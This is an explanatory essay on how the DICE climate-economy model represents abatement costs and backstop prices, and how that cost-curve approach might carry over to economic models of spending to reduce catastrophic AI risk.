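# Climate abatement cost curves and backstop technologies as a precedent for modeling AI safety spending

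## What the climate and AI risk models have in common

An abatement cost curve gives the cost of cutting pollution by a given amount. Since about 1990, climate economists have used such curves in their models to work out how fast the world should reduce its greenhouse gas emissions. More recently, some economists have asked how much society should spend to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Their models also need a formula linking spending to results, but these economists have much less evidence to base it on.

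Some models of catastrophic risk already borrow from environmental economics. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, note that their formula for catastrophe risk closely resembles the economist Nancy Stokey's 1998 formula for environmental damage. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI catastrophe using mathematics from older models of environmental catastrophes. Neither paper adopts the abatement cost curve.

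### How DICE works

The best-known climate-economy model is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the Yale economist William Nordhaus developed. The main published account of the current version, DICE-2023, is *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024). DICE treats the world as a single economy that makes one all-purpose good, and an imaginary planner decides how to use that good.

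The planner has three uses for output. Consumption makes people better off now. Investment adds to the stock of machines and buildings, which raises later output. Abatement cuts emissions below what they would be without policy. The Ramsey model, long the standard in growth theory, includes only the first two uses. Barrage and Nordhaus add the third and treat it as another kind of investment, in which society gives up some consumption today to reduce climate damage in the future.

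Production causes emissions, which build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet after a delay. Warming reduces output, by about 3 percent at 3 °C above preindustrial temperatures in DICE-2023. Suppose the economy could produce 100 units in some year, but warming reduces this by 3 percent and abatement uses 1 percent of the remainder. About 96 units are left to divide between consumption and investment. If the planner spent nothing on abatement, 97 units would be left, but later years would be hotter and poorer.

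The planner compares the one unit lost now with the output saved later by adding up the well-being of all generations, giving less weight to an extra dollar when people are richer and to well-being the later it comes. Together these adjustments produce a discount rate, which matters a great deal over long periods. For example, $1,000 of damage fifty years from now counts as about $228 today at a rate of 3 percent a year, but $608 at 1 percent.

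The planner is a hypothetical decision-maker, used to find the best path the world economy could take if every country cooperated and faced the same carbon price. Barrage and Nordhaus call these assumptions "highly optimistic" and warn that they make policy look cheaper and more effective than it would be.

### The cost of one more ton

The planner's main climate decision is the control rate, μ: the fraction of baseline emissions that policy removes. Baseline emissions are what the economy would emit with no climate policy at all. So μ = 0 means that nobody does anything, and μ = 1 means that net emissions are zero. (Confusingly, Barrage and Nordhaus also have a scenario named "Base", which includes existing policies and starts from a control rate of 5 percent.)

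Marginal abatement cost is the cost of removing one more ton at a given control rate. It rises with the control rate because a sensible planner makes the cheap cuts first. Suppose an economy emits 100 tons a year. Plugging gas leaks would remove 25 tons at $10 a ton, closing coal plants another 25 at $50, and electrifying vehicles another 25 at $150. Machines can also pull any quantity of carbon dioxide out of the air for $400 a ton.

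| Tons removed | Control rate | Cost of the last ton | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | $10 | $250 |
| 50 | 0.50 | $50 | $1,500 |
| 75 | 0.75 | $150 | $5,250 |
| 100 | 1.00 | $400 | $15,250 |

The first half of the job costs $1,500 and the second half $13,750.

The air-capture machines are the backstop technology in this example, which means they can replace all emitting sources, without limit, at a known though high price. They could handle all 100 tons, but the planner needs them only for the last 25, after the cheaper options run out. The backstop price is the marginal abatement cost at which emissions reach zero, here $400. DICE doesn't specify the backstop technology, which could be solar or wind power, safe nuclear power, or something not yet discovered. DICE also uses a smooth curve instead of the four steps, but the idea is the same.

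How far up the curve the planner should go depends on the social cost of carbon, which is the discounted damage done by one more ton of CO2, in money. If that is $100, the leaks and the coal plants are worth dealing with and the vehicles are not, so the planner stops after cutting 50 tons. At $200 the planner cuts 75. Cutting emissions to zero is worthwhile only if the social cost of carbon reaches $400. The standard version of DICE follows the same rule. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, which uses a modified DICE, explains in its methods section that marginal abatement cost in the standard version equals the marginal damage per ton in every period. The social cost of carbon also depends on policy. An extra ton does more harm in a hotter world, so the social cost is lower when policy is strict than when it is lax.

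### Adding a catastrophe

A growth model with catastrophe risk, like a climate model, has a planner who gives up consumption to reduce harm, but the harm is different. Warming reduces output by a few percent each year, while a catastrophe either happens or does not, and recovery is impossible if it does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, caused by any dangerous technology, including engineered diseases. Gan considers only an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

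These models describe the danger by a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, the hazard rate stays at 0.01 a month, which adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over twelve months. The probability of a catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's risk counts only if the catastrophe has not already happened. The gap widens as the cumulative hazard grows. A cumulative hazard of 1 gives a probability of 63 percent, and one of about 1.39 gives 75 percent.

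Unlike a one-off gamble, a constant hazard rate, however small, makes catastrophe certain eventually. At 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving five centuries is under 1 percent. If the hazard instead starts at 1 percent a year and halves every decade, its sum over all future time is only about 0.14, and civilization has an 87 percent chance of never suffering the catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show more generally that long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite. A planner who cares about the distant future therefore has to consider the hazard's whole path as well as this year's level.

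The planner can lower the hazard by giving up consumption. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, current technology sets a maximum level of consumption, and the planner chooses what fraction of it people actually enjoy. The rest is spent on safety, which includes both resources put into something like pandemic detection and output that society forgoes because it has banned a risky production process. In an earlier version of the model, as Growiec and Prettner (2025) recount in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economy produced separate "safety goods" that lowered the hazard. Withheld output is closer to DICE, where abatement is also deducted from what people could otherwise have had.

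In return, the planner gets a better chance of having a future, so the model needs a value for that future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the discounted well-being of all future people, weighted by the chance that civilization lasts long enough for them to enjoy it. The value of safety in one period therefore depends on safety in others, since preventing a catastrophe this year is worth less if another is likely next year.

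Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a more practical figure. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. That is around 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Jones can therefore weigh the benefit of reducing risk to people alive today against consumption, without counting future generations.

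The price of risk plays the same role as the social cost of carbon in DICE. In both cases, the planner keeps spending until the last dollar buys only a dollar's worth of avoided harm. However, Jones models a single risk that either strikes or doesn't at the end of a period of about ten years, rather than a continuing hazard. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to convert between the two, which is easy when the risk is small. For example, a 1 percent risk over ten years is the same as a steady hazard of about 0.1 percent a year.

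### One relation, written in two directions

Climate economists normally use a cost curve, which gives the cost of a given reduction in emissions. AI risk models use a safety production function, which gives the catastrophe risk that remains after a given amount of safety spending. A production function is the inverse of a cost function, so either can be derived from the other. In the table above, for example, the cost function gives $5,250 as the cost of removing 75 tons, and the production function gives 75 tons as the amount removed for $5,250.

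To do this for AI, we need a counterpart to the control rate. Some of the catastrophe risk may remain no matter how much is spent. The mitigable risk is the part that spending could remove, and the mitigated fraction, m, is the share of the mitigable risk that spending has removed. In Jones's central case, the risk with no safety spending is 1 percent, and half of it is mitigable. If spending lowers the total risk to 0.75 percent, it has removed half of the mitigable risk, so m is 0.5, even though three quarters of the original risk remains.

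With that definition, the invented table becomes a cost curve for AI safety if we replace "tons removed" with "percent of the mitigable risk removed" and state the dollar amounts in billions.

Let C(m) be the cost of reaching m, and let F(x) be the m that a budget of x achieves. Then F is the inverse of C, and wherever both curves are smooth, their slopes are reciprocals, F′(x) = 1/C′(m). If the next ton costs $150 to remove, the next dollar removes 1/150 of a ton.

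Convexity and diminishing returns are the same property. A rising cost curve is convex if it gets steeper, so that each further unit of reduction costs more than the one before. Each additional dollar therefore buys less reduction, which is what diminishing returns means. In the table, the first $1,500 removes 50 tons, the next $3,750 removes 25, and the final $10,000 removes another 25.

The climate and AI risk models both use the word "convex", but they apply it to different curves, which can be confusing. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, the working-paper version of Barrage and Nordhaus's study (2023), describes the abatement cost function as "highly convex", meaning that costs rise ever more steeply as abatement increases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the *hazard rate* is convex in the share of output that people consume, which they say gives diminishing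 returns to safety efforts. The hazard falls quickly when people first give up some consumption, then levels off as they give up more. Both assumptions therefore describe diminishing returns. Anyone who doubts that safety research has diminishing returns (perhaps because the first few million dollars achieve little until there is a working field) must also doubt that its cost curve is convex.

Gan's model includes an example of an AI lab with limited compute, meaning the specialized chips and data centers that the lab divides among its customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. Safety research starts with 5 percent of the compute. In the illustrative scenario, moving all of the lab's compute into safety research multiplies the safety share by 20 but speeds up learning only about 2.7 times. Under the same assumption, learning twice as fast takes nine times as much compute.

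The inversion works only under certain conditions. More spending must always reduce the risk further, because if the production function goes flat, many budgets give the same result, which then has no single cost. A level of safety that no budget achieves has no finite cost. Everything else that affects the risk, such as how capable the technology is, must stay fixed while spending varies. The budget must also include all the spending that produced the safety, so if this year's safety depends on research from ten years ago, we cannot work out its cost from this year's budget alone.

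This algebra supplies no evidence, and the two fields differ greatly in how much they have. Barrage and Nordhaus derive their cost function from detailed models of the processes that emit greenhouse gases and of what could replace them. Those estimates are controversial, but emissions can be counted in tons and the technologies have prices. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. The climate curve also rises partly because the planner can sort the options by price and start with the cheapest. A planner who does not know which safety methods work cannot sort them that way, so the order of actual spending may be nothing like the order the curve assumes.

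A formula for AI safety spending requires much the same choices as the DICE climate model: how steeply cost rises, whether it stops at a backstop price, how high the whole curve sits, and whether past spending lowers it. A planner must also decide whether to use the curve to find the best budget or the cheapest way to stay within a fixed limit. Climate economists have debated these choices for more than three decades, but the ones they made for climate may not all suit AI risk.

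## How DICE writes the cost of cutting emissions

DICE replaces the four steps of the invented table with one smooth curve. The curve gives the cost of abatement as a share of world output, Λ (lambda):

Λ = θ1·μ^θ2

Here μ is the control rate, and θ2 is the curvature exponent, which sets how sharply costs climb. The parameter θ1 is the share of output needed to remove all emissions, because μ^θ2 equals 1 when μ is 1. Barrage and Nordhaus call θ1 the "intercept", which is a little misleading because the cost is zero at μ = 0 and equals θ1 at μ = 1.

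Suppose θ1 is 0.10, so removing all emissions would cost 10 percent of output. With an exponent of 1, removing half of them would cost 5 percent. With an exponent of 2, it would cost 2.5 percent, and with 2.6, the value in DICE-2023, about 1.6 percent.

### From a share of output to a price per ton

Climate policy uses prices per ton, so we need to know how many tons the spending removes. Let Y be world output in dollars, and let σ (sigma) be the tons emitted per dollar of output without climate policy. Baseline emissions are then σY tons. A control rate of μ removes μσY of them, at a total cost of Y·θ1·μ^θ2 dollars.

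Now raise μ by a tiny amount, dμ. The total cost rises by Y·θ1·θ2·μ^(θ2−1)·dμ, and the number of tons removed rises by σY·dμ. Dividing the first by the second gives the marginal abatement cost:

marginal cost = θ1·θ2·μ^(θ2−1)/σ

Output cancels, so the price of a ton does not depend on the size of the economy.

Barrage and Nordhaus don't choose θ1 directly. They choose a backstop price, pB, and require the marginal cost to equal it when μ is 1. At that point the power term is 1, so θ1·θ2/σ = pB. Rearranging gives the cost of full abatement as a share of output:

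θ1 = pB·σ/θ2

Putting this back into the marginal cost formula removes σ as well:

marginal cost = pB·μ^(θ2−1)

Two numbers, pB and θ2, therefore determine the cost of cutting each ton. Expressing that cost as a share of output also requires σ, which comes from the forecast of baseline emissions and does not depend on how hard emissions are to cut.

Both results appear as single lines in *nordhausdice.py*, a copy of the 2016 model from GAMS, the company whose software runs DICE. That code calculates abatement cost as a share of output before climate damage, which makes the formulas exact. The output equation in the 2023 working paper instead applies the abatement share to output after damage. Taken literally, this makes the true marginal cost lower than the formula gives by the damage percentage, which is small enough to ignore here.

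The average cost per ton removed is the total cost divided by μσY, or pB·μ^(θ2−1)/θ2. The last ton therefore costs θ2 times the average at any control rate. With an exponent θ2 of 2.6 and a backstop price of $515 a ton, removing every ton costs $198 a ton on average.

### The numbers in DICE-2023

The $515 is the backstop price for 2050, in 2019 dollars, which Barrage and Nordhaus estimated from the results of more detailed models. The price falls by 1 percent a year between 2020 and 2050 and by 0.1 percent a year after that, so it is about $695 in 2020 and about $490 in 2100.

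With the exponent of 2.6, the curve for 2050 looks like this:

| Control rate | Cost of the last ton | Share of backstop price | Share of full abatement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $13 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | $56 | 11% | 3% |
| 50% | $170 | 33% | 16% |
| 75% | $325 | 63% | 47% |
| 90% | $435 | 84% | 76% |
| 100% | $515 | 100% | 100% |

Cutting half of emissions costs about 16 percent as much as cutting all of them, and the last ton in that half costs about 33 percent of the backstop price. Cutting the final tenth of emissions costs roughly 95 times as much as cutting the first tenth.

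Solving the curve for the control rate at a carbon price p gives μ = (p/pB)^(1/(θ2−1)), where pB is the backstop price. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that existing climate policies amount to a worldwide carbon price of about $6 a ton. With the 2020 backstop price of $695, the formula gives (6/695)^0.625 = 0.051, or about 5 percent, the control rate they start from.

In 2020, σ is 0.291 tons per $1,000 of output, so by the formula above, the cost of full abatement, θ1, should be 695 × 0.000291/2.6, or about 0.078. But the working paper gives θ1 as 0.109062.

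The difference arises because this σ counts only industrial CO2, while the planner in DICE-2023 can also cut CO2 from land use, along with methane and other greenhouse gases. In 2020, land use adds 5.9 billion tons and the other gases add the equivalent of about 10 billion, on top of roughly 40 billion tons of industrial CO2. All abatable emissions together are therefore 1.4 times the industrial figure, and

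θ1 = 695 × 0.000291 × 1.4/2.6 ≈ 0.109

The working paper's formula for the cost of full abatement omits the factor of 1.4. Anyone who rebuilds the model from that formula and the printed σ will underestimate that cost by almost 30 percent.

In DICE, removing all emissions would have cost about 11 percent of output in 2020, but would cost only 2.7 percent in 2100. Most of the decline comes from changes in σ and the mix of gases, which reduce abatable emissions per dollar of output by about 65 percent even without climate policy. Better clean technology contributes less, since the backstop price falls by only about 30 percent over those eighty years.

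The exponent of 2.6, the θ1 of 0.109062 and the σ of 0.291 appear only in the April 2023 working paper, which Barrage and Nordhaus circulated as a preliminary version. Their March 2024 article repeats the $515, both rates of decline, the 1.4 ratio and the fall from 11 to 2.7 percent, but its main text gives the cost equation without a value for the exponent.

However, the exponent is easy to check against the article's results. In 2050, its three main policy scenarios have control rates of 27, 39 and 55 percent and carbon prices of $63, $115 and $200. The formula 515·μ^1.6 gives prices of $63, $114 and $198, which match to within the rounding of the control rates.

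The two versions differ in other parts of the model, including the discount rate, and this changes the recommended policy. The optimal control rate for 2100 is 76 percent in the working paper and 84 percent in the article. DICEModel.jl's *DICE2023 (single region) Results* also has 84 percent. It tests a rewrite of the model in another programming language against the official user's manual of May 2024. The cost curve can come from either version, but an optimal path should be labeled with the version it comes from.

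### Earlier versions

The formula has kept the same form since at least 2007, while its two parameters have changed.

| Version | Starting backstop price per ton of CO2 | Exponent | How the backstop price changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE-2007 | $319 for 2005, in 2005 dollars | 2.8 | Falls gradually toward half |
| DICE-2013 | $344 for 2010, in 2005 dollars | 2.8 | Falls 2.5% every five years |
| DICE-2016 | $550 for 2015, in 2010 dollars | 2.6 | Falls 2.5% every five years |
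| DICE-2023 | about $695 for 2020, in 2019 dollars | 2.6 | Falls 1% a year to 2050, then 0.1% |

The 2007 values come from *dice_main.lst*, a listing of the code behind Nordhaus's book of that period, and the 2013 values come from the user's manual he wrote with Paul Sztorc. The 2007 code gives the backstop price as $1,170 per ton of carbon. A ton of carbon produces about 3.67 tons of CO2 when it burns, so the price is $319 per ton of CO2. Reading the $1,170 as a price per ton of CO2 would make the 2007 backstop look far more expensive than any later one.

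The table exaggerates how much the backstop price has risen, because each version uses a different year's dollars and starts from a different date. The 2016 version's price for 2050 is about $461 in 2010 dollars. US consumer prices rose roughly 17 percent between 2010 and 2019, so that is about $540 in the 2019 dollars used by DICE-2023. DICE-2023's price for 2050 is slightly lower, at $515.

The cost of full abatement rose more clearly. Under the formula, it was 5.6 percent of output in 2005 in the 2007 version, 7.4 percent in 2015 in the 2016 version, and 11 percent in 2020 in the latest one. Much of the last increase comes from adding land use and the other gases. For industrial CO2 alone, the 2020 figure would be 7.8 percent, as calculated above.

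Lowering the exponent from 2.8 to 2.6 makes partial emissions cuts more expensive. The backstop price fixes the marginal cost of cutting the last ton of emissions, so making the curve less convex raises marginal cost at every control rate between zero and 100 percent. At a control rate of 50 percent, the last ton cut costs 29 percent of the backstop price with an exponent of 2.8 and 33 percent with 2.6. The total cost of reaching 50 percent is about 24 percent higher with the lower exponent.

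In a model of AI risk too, a higher exponent makes every partial reduction in risk cheaper if the price of removing the last of the mitigable risk stays the same. A modeler who thinks safety is a hard problem might mistakenly express this with a high exponent. Making safety more expensive across the whole range requires a higher backstop price or a lower exponent.

### What the formula assumes

A power function builds in several assumptions, whatever the values of pB and θ2. One is that marginal cost starts at zero and rises slowly, reaching only 32 cents a ton at a control rate of 1 percent in 2050. This leaves out measures that save money, such as insulation that pays for itself, and any fixed cost that society would have to pay before it could cut anything. It also means that if emissions do any harm at all, doing nothing, which would be a corner solution (an optimum at the edge of the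 possible range), can never be the best policy.

Other shapes besides a single power are also reasonable. *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies*, which uses the regional climate-economy model RICE50+, fits marginal costs to data on how much industrial CO2 each region would cut at various carbon prices. The best fit among the curves it compares has two terms, one proportional to μ and the other to μ^4, so marginal cost rises in a nearly straight line at first and much more steeply later. Like DICE's curve, this one starts at zero, but it can represent a long stretch of moderately priced cuts followed by a few very expensive ones better than DICE's single exponent can.

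At the other end of the curve, the last ton has a finite price. In DICE the marginal cost curve passes through the backstop price at μ = 1 and keeps rising, whereas a true backstop would make it flat once the planner started using it, as the air-capture machines did in the invented example. DICE-2023 allows control rates of up to 110 percent after 2120, meaning that society removes more greenhouse gas than it emits, and at 110 percent the last ton costs 16 percent more than the backstop price. *Optimal climate policy with negative emissions* (2023) argues that DICE is wrong to give abatement and carbon removal the same marginal cost, because they are different activities.

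Cost also scales with output. If the economy doubles in size while σ stays the same, the same percentage cut requires removing twice as many tons and costs twice as much. DICE assumes that larger programs have no economies of scale and don't run short of resources such as good wind farm sites.

The curve also assumes that the world makes its cuts wherever they are cheapest. The 2007 code includes a correction for cases where only some countries take part. If the countries responsible for half of emissions make all the cuts, they must cut twice as deeply to achieve the same global control rate. With an exponent of 2.8, this makes the total cost about 3.5 times as high. DICE-2023 assumes full participation. It also applies one control rate to CO2 and the other abatable gases, though Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that some sources, such as methane from cattle, may be harder to control.

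Abatement costs in DICE fall over time because the backstop price and σ both follow a schedule that the modeler sets in advance. The backstop is 26 percent cheaper in 2050 than in 2020, whether the planner spends heavily in the meantime or does nothing. The working paper calls the evidence that innovation responds to prices and regulations "overwhelming", but Barrage and Nordhaus leave the effect out because economists understand it poorly and it makes the model harder to solve.

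Finally, the cost in any period depends on the control rate in that period and not on anything that came before. *Approximate calculations of the net economic impact of global warming mitigation targets*, which uses DICE's standard cost function, describes the cost as an instantaneous loss of output. An economy that raises its control rate from 5 percent to 60 percent in one step pays the same that year as an economy that has been at 60 percent for decades. In reality, the first would have to scrap power stations and factories that still had years of use left.

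Barrage and Nordhaus deal with this by adding a speed limit outside the cost function. The control rate can rise by at most 12 percentage points every five years, a figure they took from runs of more detailed models under extremely high carbon prices. In the official results, the optimal policy and the 2 °C policy both reach 24 percent in 2030, the most the limit allows. With a discount rate of 1 percent, the control rate is 24 percent in 2030, 48 percent in 2040 and 72 percent in 2050, so the limit, rather than the cost curve, determines how fast abatement rises throughout that period.

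## How the curve shaped the optimal carbon policy

The planner in DICE cuts emissions until the marginal abatement cost reaches the social cost of carbon. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, adds that the optimal carbon tax equals the social cost of carbon only when the control rate is not at one of its bounds. If the planner would otherwise cut more than 100 percent of emissions, or cut them faster than the model allows, the tax stays below the social cost of carbon.

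The formula from the previous section, μ = (p/pB)^(1/(θ2−1)), gives the optimal control rate when the carbon price p equals the social cost of carbon. For a given θ2, the rate depends only on the ratio of p to the backstop price pB. DICE-2023 sets θ2 to 2.6, which makes the power 0.625, so doubling the carbon price raises the control rate by 54 percent.

### Testing the formula

Barrage and Nordhaus give the optimal carbon price in their working paper as $90 in 2040 and $148 in 2060. The backstop price is about $569 in the first of those years and $510 in the second. The formula then gives

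- 2040: (90/569)^0.625 = 0.32
- 2060: (148/510)^0.625 = 0.46

and the working paper's control rates are 32 and 46 percent. It lists prices for ten scenarios in both years, and the formula reproduces all twenty control rates to within a percentage point.

That match confirms the curve but doesn't show whether a policy is optimal. It is just as close in the scenario that continues current policies, because the carbon price and the control rate are both read from the same curve. Testing the optimality rule requires comparing the carbon price with the social cost of carbon. In the published article, the optimal policy for 2050 has a carbon price of $115 and a social cost of carbon of $125. The gap probably arises because one control rate covers all the abatable gases, while the social cost of carbon counts the damage from CO2 alone. Using the rule with DICE-2023 will likely produce errors of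 this size.

### What the exponent does

The social cost of carbon depends on policy, but not very strongly. In the working paper, it is $61 in 2020 under current policies and $53 under the optimal policy. So we can learn a good deal by holding the carbon price fixed and changing only the abatement cost curve.

There are two ways to vary the exponent. A modeler who trusts the estimate for the last ton will keep the backstop price at $569 and let the total cost of full abatement change. A modeler who has a better estimate of the total cost can hold that fixed and change the backstop price instead. At an exponent of 2.6, removing every ton in 2040 costs an average of $219 a ton. Keeping that average requires a backstop price of $438 at an exponent of 2 and $657 at an exponent of 3.

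The table gives the control rate in 2040 under each approach, at the optimal price of $90 and at a price of $400.

| Exponent | $90, backstop price fixed | $90, full cost fixed | $400, backstop price fixed | $400, full cost fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3% | 8% | 49% | 100% |
| 2 | 16% | 21% | 70% | 91% |
| 2.6 | 32% | 32% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 84% | 78% |

A higher exponent always means more abatement if the backstop price is held fixed. If the cost of full abatement is held fixed instead, a higher exponent makes the early tons cheaper and the late tons more expensive. A planner who wants only the early tons then abates more, but at $400 the planner also wants most of the late tons, so a higher exponent leads to less abatement.

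As the exponent approaches 1, the optimal policy becomes all or nothing. Every ton then costs the same to cut, so the planner cuts nothing while the carbon price is below that cost and everything once it is above. At a carbon price of $90, the planner would cut nothing, since the constant cost per ton would be $569 if the modeler had fixed the backstop price and $219 if the modeler had fixed the full cost of eliminating emissions.

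The range from 16 to 40 percent is a concern for anyone who wants to use the formula for AI risk, where no measurements exist to guide the choice of exponent. At this ratio of prices, a modeler who picks 3 rather than 2 because it seems reasonable makes the optimal mitigated fraction two and a half times as large.

### The policy that DICE-2023 recommends

In the working paper, the optimal policy follows this path. The prices marked "about" come from applying the formula to the control rates.

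| Year | Control rate | Carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5% | $6 |
| 2030 | 24% | about $64 |
| 2040 | 32% | $90 |
| 2050 | 40% | about $119 |
| 2060 | 46% | $148 |
| 2100 | 76% | about $316 |

Under the optimal policy, the planet warms by 2.7 °C by 2100, compared with 3.8 °C under current policies. Emissions don't reach zero this century. They barely fall between 2020 and 2050, from 43.2 billion tons of CO2 to 40.5 billion, because the control rate is a share of baseline emissions and the baseline keeps growing. Abatement costs roughly 0.2 percent of output in 2030, 0.5 percent in 2050 and 1.3 percent in 2100.

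The published article has a slightly stricter optimum, with 2.6 °C of warming in 2100. Barrage and Nordhaus estimate its benefit over current policies at about $120 trillion in present value, a little less than one year of world output. They observe that the "wealth hill" is flat near the top. A policy that holds warming to 2 °C cuts emissions much more deeply but still gains $107 trillion. A planner who got the exponent somewhat wrong would choose a noticeably different control rate without losing much.

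### Why effort starts low and rises

Economists call this pattern the policy ramp. Emissions cuts start modest and deepen later, while the carbon price rises throughout. The ramp has been the policy most closely associated with DICE, and critics have blamed it for encouraging delay.

In *Modeling myths* (2021), Grubb, Wieners and Yang attribute the ramp largely to how DICE and similar models represent abatement costs. They argue that these costs fall over time whatever the planner does, which makes it cheaper to wait. They attribute the rest of the ramp to rising climate damage.

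In the formula, the growth rate of the control rate equals the growth rate of the carbon price plus the rate at which the backstop price falls, divided by θ2 − 1. Between 2040 and 2060, the optimal carbon price grows by 2.5 percent a year and the backstop price falls by about 0.55 percent a year. Dividing their sum by 1.6, the value of θ2 − 1, gives growth of 1.9 percent a year, which takes the control rate from 32 to 46 percent. The falling backstop price therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the rise. If the backstop price stayed at $569 after 2040 and the carbon price followed the same path, the control rate would still reach 69 percent in 2100, compared with 76 percent.

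Grubb and colleagues seem to overrate the importance of falling costs because their cost term is a share of output. In DICE-2016, that term at first falls by about 2 percent a year, and 1.5 points of that come from the decline in σ, the emissions per dollar of output. But when σ falls, a given percentage cut also removes fewer tons and prevents less damage. The lower cost and the smaller benefit cancel, which is why σ is missing from the formula for the control rate. Only the remaining half point, the decline in the backstop price, makes a ton cheaper to remove.

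Even that half point gives the planner little reason to hold back now. Each period's cuts depend on that period's carbon price and backstop price. A cheaper backstop in 2080 makes the cuts in 2080 deeper, but it affects the cuts in 2030 only by making the future a little cooler, which slightly lowers the damage from a ton emitted in 2030. (It would matter much more if the planner had a fixed quantity of emissions to allocate over time.)

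So most of the ramp comes from the rising carbon price, which has its own causes. DICE assumes that damage is proportional to output, so the same warming destroys more in a richer world. Damage also grows with the square of the temperature increase, so each extra tenth of a degree does more harm than the last.

A higher discount rate makes the carbon price start lower and climb faster. With a constant discount rate of 5 percent a year, the social cost of carbon in the working paper is $33 in 2020 and more than doubles by 2050. At 1 percent, it starts at $429 and rises by only about 40 percent. At a high rate, the calculation mainly counts damage in the next few decades, which increases as the world gets richer and hotter. Damage in the distant future dominates at a low rate, and it depends little on whether the ton is emitted in 2020 or 2050.

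The cost curve also affects the ramp because its first ton is free, so the optimal policy includes some abatement from the start. If the first ton cost $60 instead, the planner would wait until about 2025 to begin, because the optimal policy's social cost of carbon is $53 in 2020 and $62 in 2025.

Because the abatement cost curve is convex, the optimal policy cuts emissions gradually, starting with the cheap tons and adding more expensive ones as the carbon price rises. If every ton in a given year instead cost the same, at the average for full abatement (about $200 around the middle of the century), a planner facing the optimal price path would do nothing for decades and then remove all emissions at once in the 2070s.

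A more convex cost curve also makes the control rate rise less over time. With the same backstop price and optimal carbon price path, an exponent of 2 gives control rates of 16 percent in 2040 and 64 percent in 2100, a fourfold increase. An exponent of 3 gives 40 and 80 percent, a doubling.

### How far discounting and damages move the optimum

In Barrage and Nordhaus's standard run, the discount rate falls from 4.5 percent in 2020 to 3.4 percent in 2100. They also run the model with constant discount rates and with damages roughly three times as large, but keep the same cost curve.

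| Run | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Control rate, 2050 | Control rate, 2100 | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $53 | 40% | 76% | 2.7 °C |
| 5% discount rate | $33 | 30% | 56% | 3.0 °C |
| 4% | $51 | 36% | 66% | 2.9 °C |
| 3% | $87 | 47% | 79% | 2.6 °C |
| 2% | $170 | 64% | 95% | 2.2 °C |
| 1% | $429 | 72% | 100% | 1.9 °C |
| Tripled damages | $132 | 67% | 100% | 1.9 °C |

Because of the curve's shape, the control rate varies less than the carbon price. In 2060, the carbon price is 4.7 times as high at a 1 percent discount rate as at 5 percent, but the control rate is only 2.6 times as high (90 percent versus 34 percent). The choice of discount rate or damage estimate can still lower the optimal warming from about 3 °C to less than 2 °C.

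The low start also depends on these choices. Putting each run's 2020 social cost of carbon into the formula, with the 2020 backstop price of $695 and no limit on speed, gives an immediate control rate of about 15 percent with a discount rate of 5 percent, 20 percent in the standard run, and 74 percent with a discount rate of 1 percent. The last figure is somewhat too high, because such fast cuts would themselves reduce the damage from an extra ton. Even so, a policy that starts near 74 percent is not gradual, although it uses the same cost curve.

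The speed limit hides this in the actual runs. The carbon price in 2040 is $176 in the 1 percent run, the 2 percent run and the run with tripled damages, although their social costs of carbon differ widely. All three have reached 48 percent, the highest control rate the limit allows that year. The $176 price is therefore the marginal cost at that point on the curve, not an estimate of climate damage.

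Grubb and colleagues tried an even larger change, multiplying the damages in DICE-2016 by five. Abatement was higher, but it still rose steadily until emissions reached zero. They got the same pattern with the economist Martin Weitzman's damage function, which resembles DICE's up to about 2.5 °C of warming and then rises much faster.

They take this as evidence that the cost side determines the shape. A power function does have this property: if the carbon price is five times as high in every year, the formula makes every control rate 2.7 times as high, up to the limit of 100 percent. The whole path moves up and keeps its growth rate. But that would be true of a flat path as well. The power function preserves the shape of the price path, and the price was already rising before anyone multiplied it. What Grubb and colleagues show is that larger damages alone don't remove the ramp, and that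 is weaker than showing that the cost curve created it. (They do get a much flatter path when they let early cuts make later ones cheaper, which changes the structure of the cost function rather than its parameters.)

### Stricter optima without a new cost curve

Several economists have used DICE to defend the limits in the Paris Agreement, which aims to keep warming well below 2 °C. Grubb and colleagues cite Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern, who in 2015 extended the model to include steeply rising damages, climate risk and a more detailed account of what drives economic growth. In 2020, two other groups reached similar conclusions in different ways.

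Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, started from DICE-2016, in which the optimal warming by 2100 is 3.5 °C, and updated it piece by piece. Better equations for the carbon cycle and the planet's response to heat lowered the optimum to just under 3 °C. A newer damage estimate, 6.7 percent of output at 3 °C instead of 2.1 percent, lowered it to 2.2 °C. Lower emissions of other greenhouse gases reduced it to 2.0 °C. Allowing net removal of CO2 from 2050 changed the optimum by less than 0.1 °C in their main runs, and limiting how fast emissions could be cut raised it slightly.

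The results above all use Nordhaus's discounting. When Hänsel and colleagues replaced it with the median answers from a survey of 173 experts, the optimal warming fell to 1.4 °C. Their list of updates includes neither the exponent nor the backstop price, so neither explains the 2.1 °C drop in recommended warming. However, one update makes the planner's job easier by lowering the other greenhouse gases at no cost, because DICE-2016 takes those gases as given.

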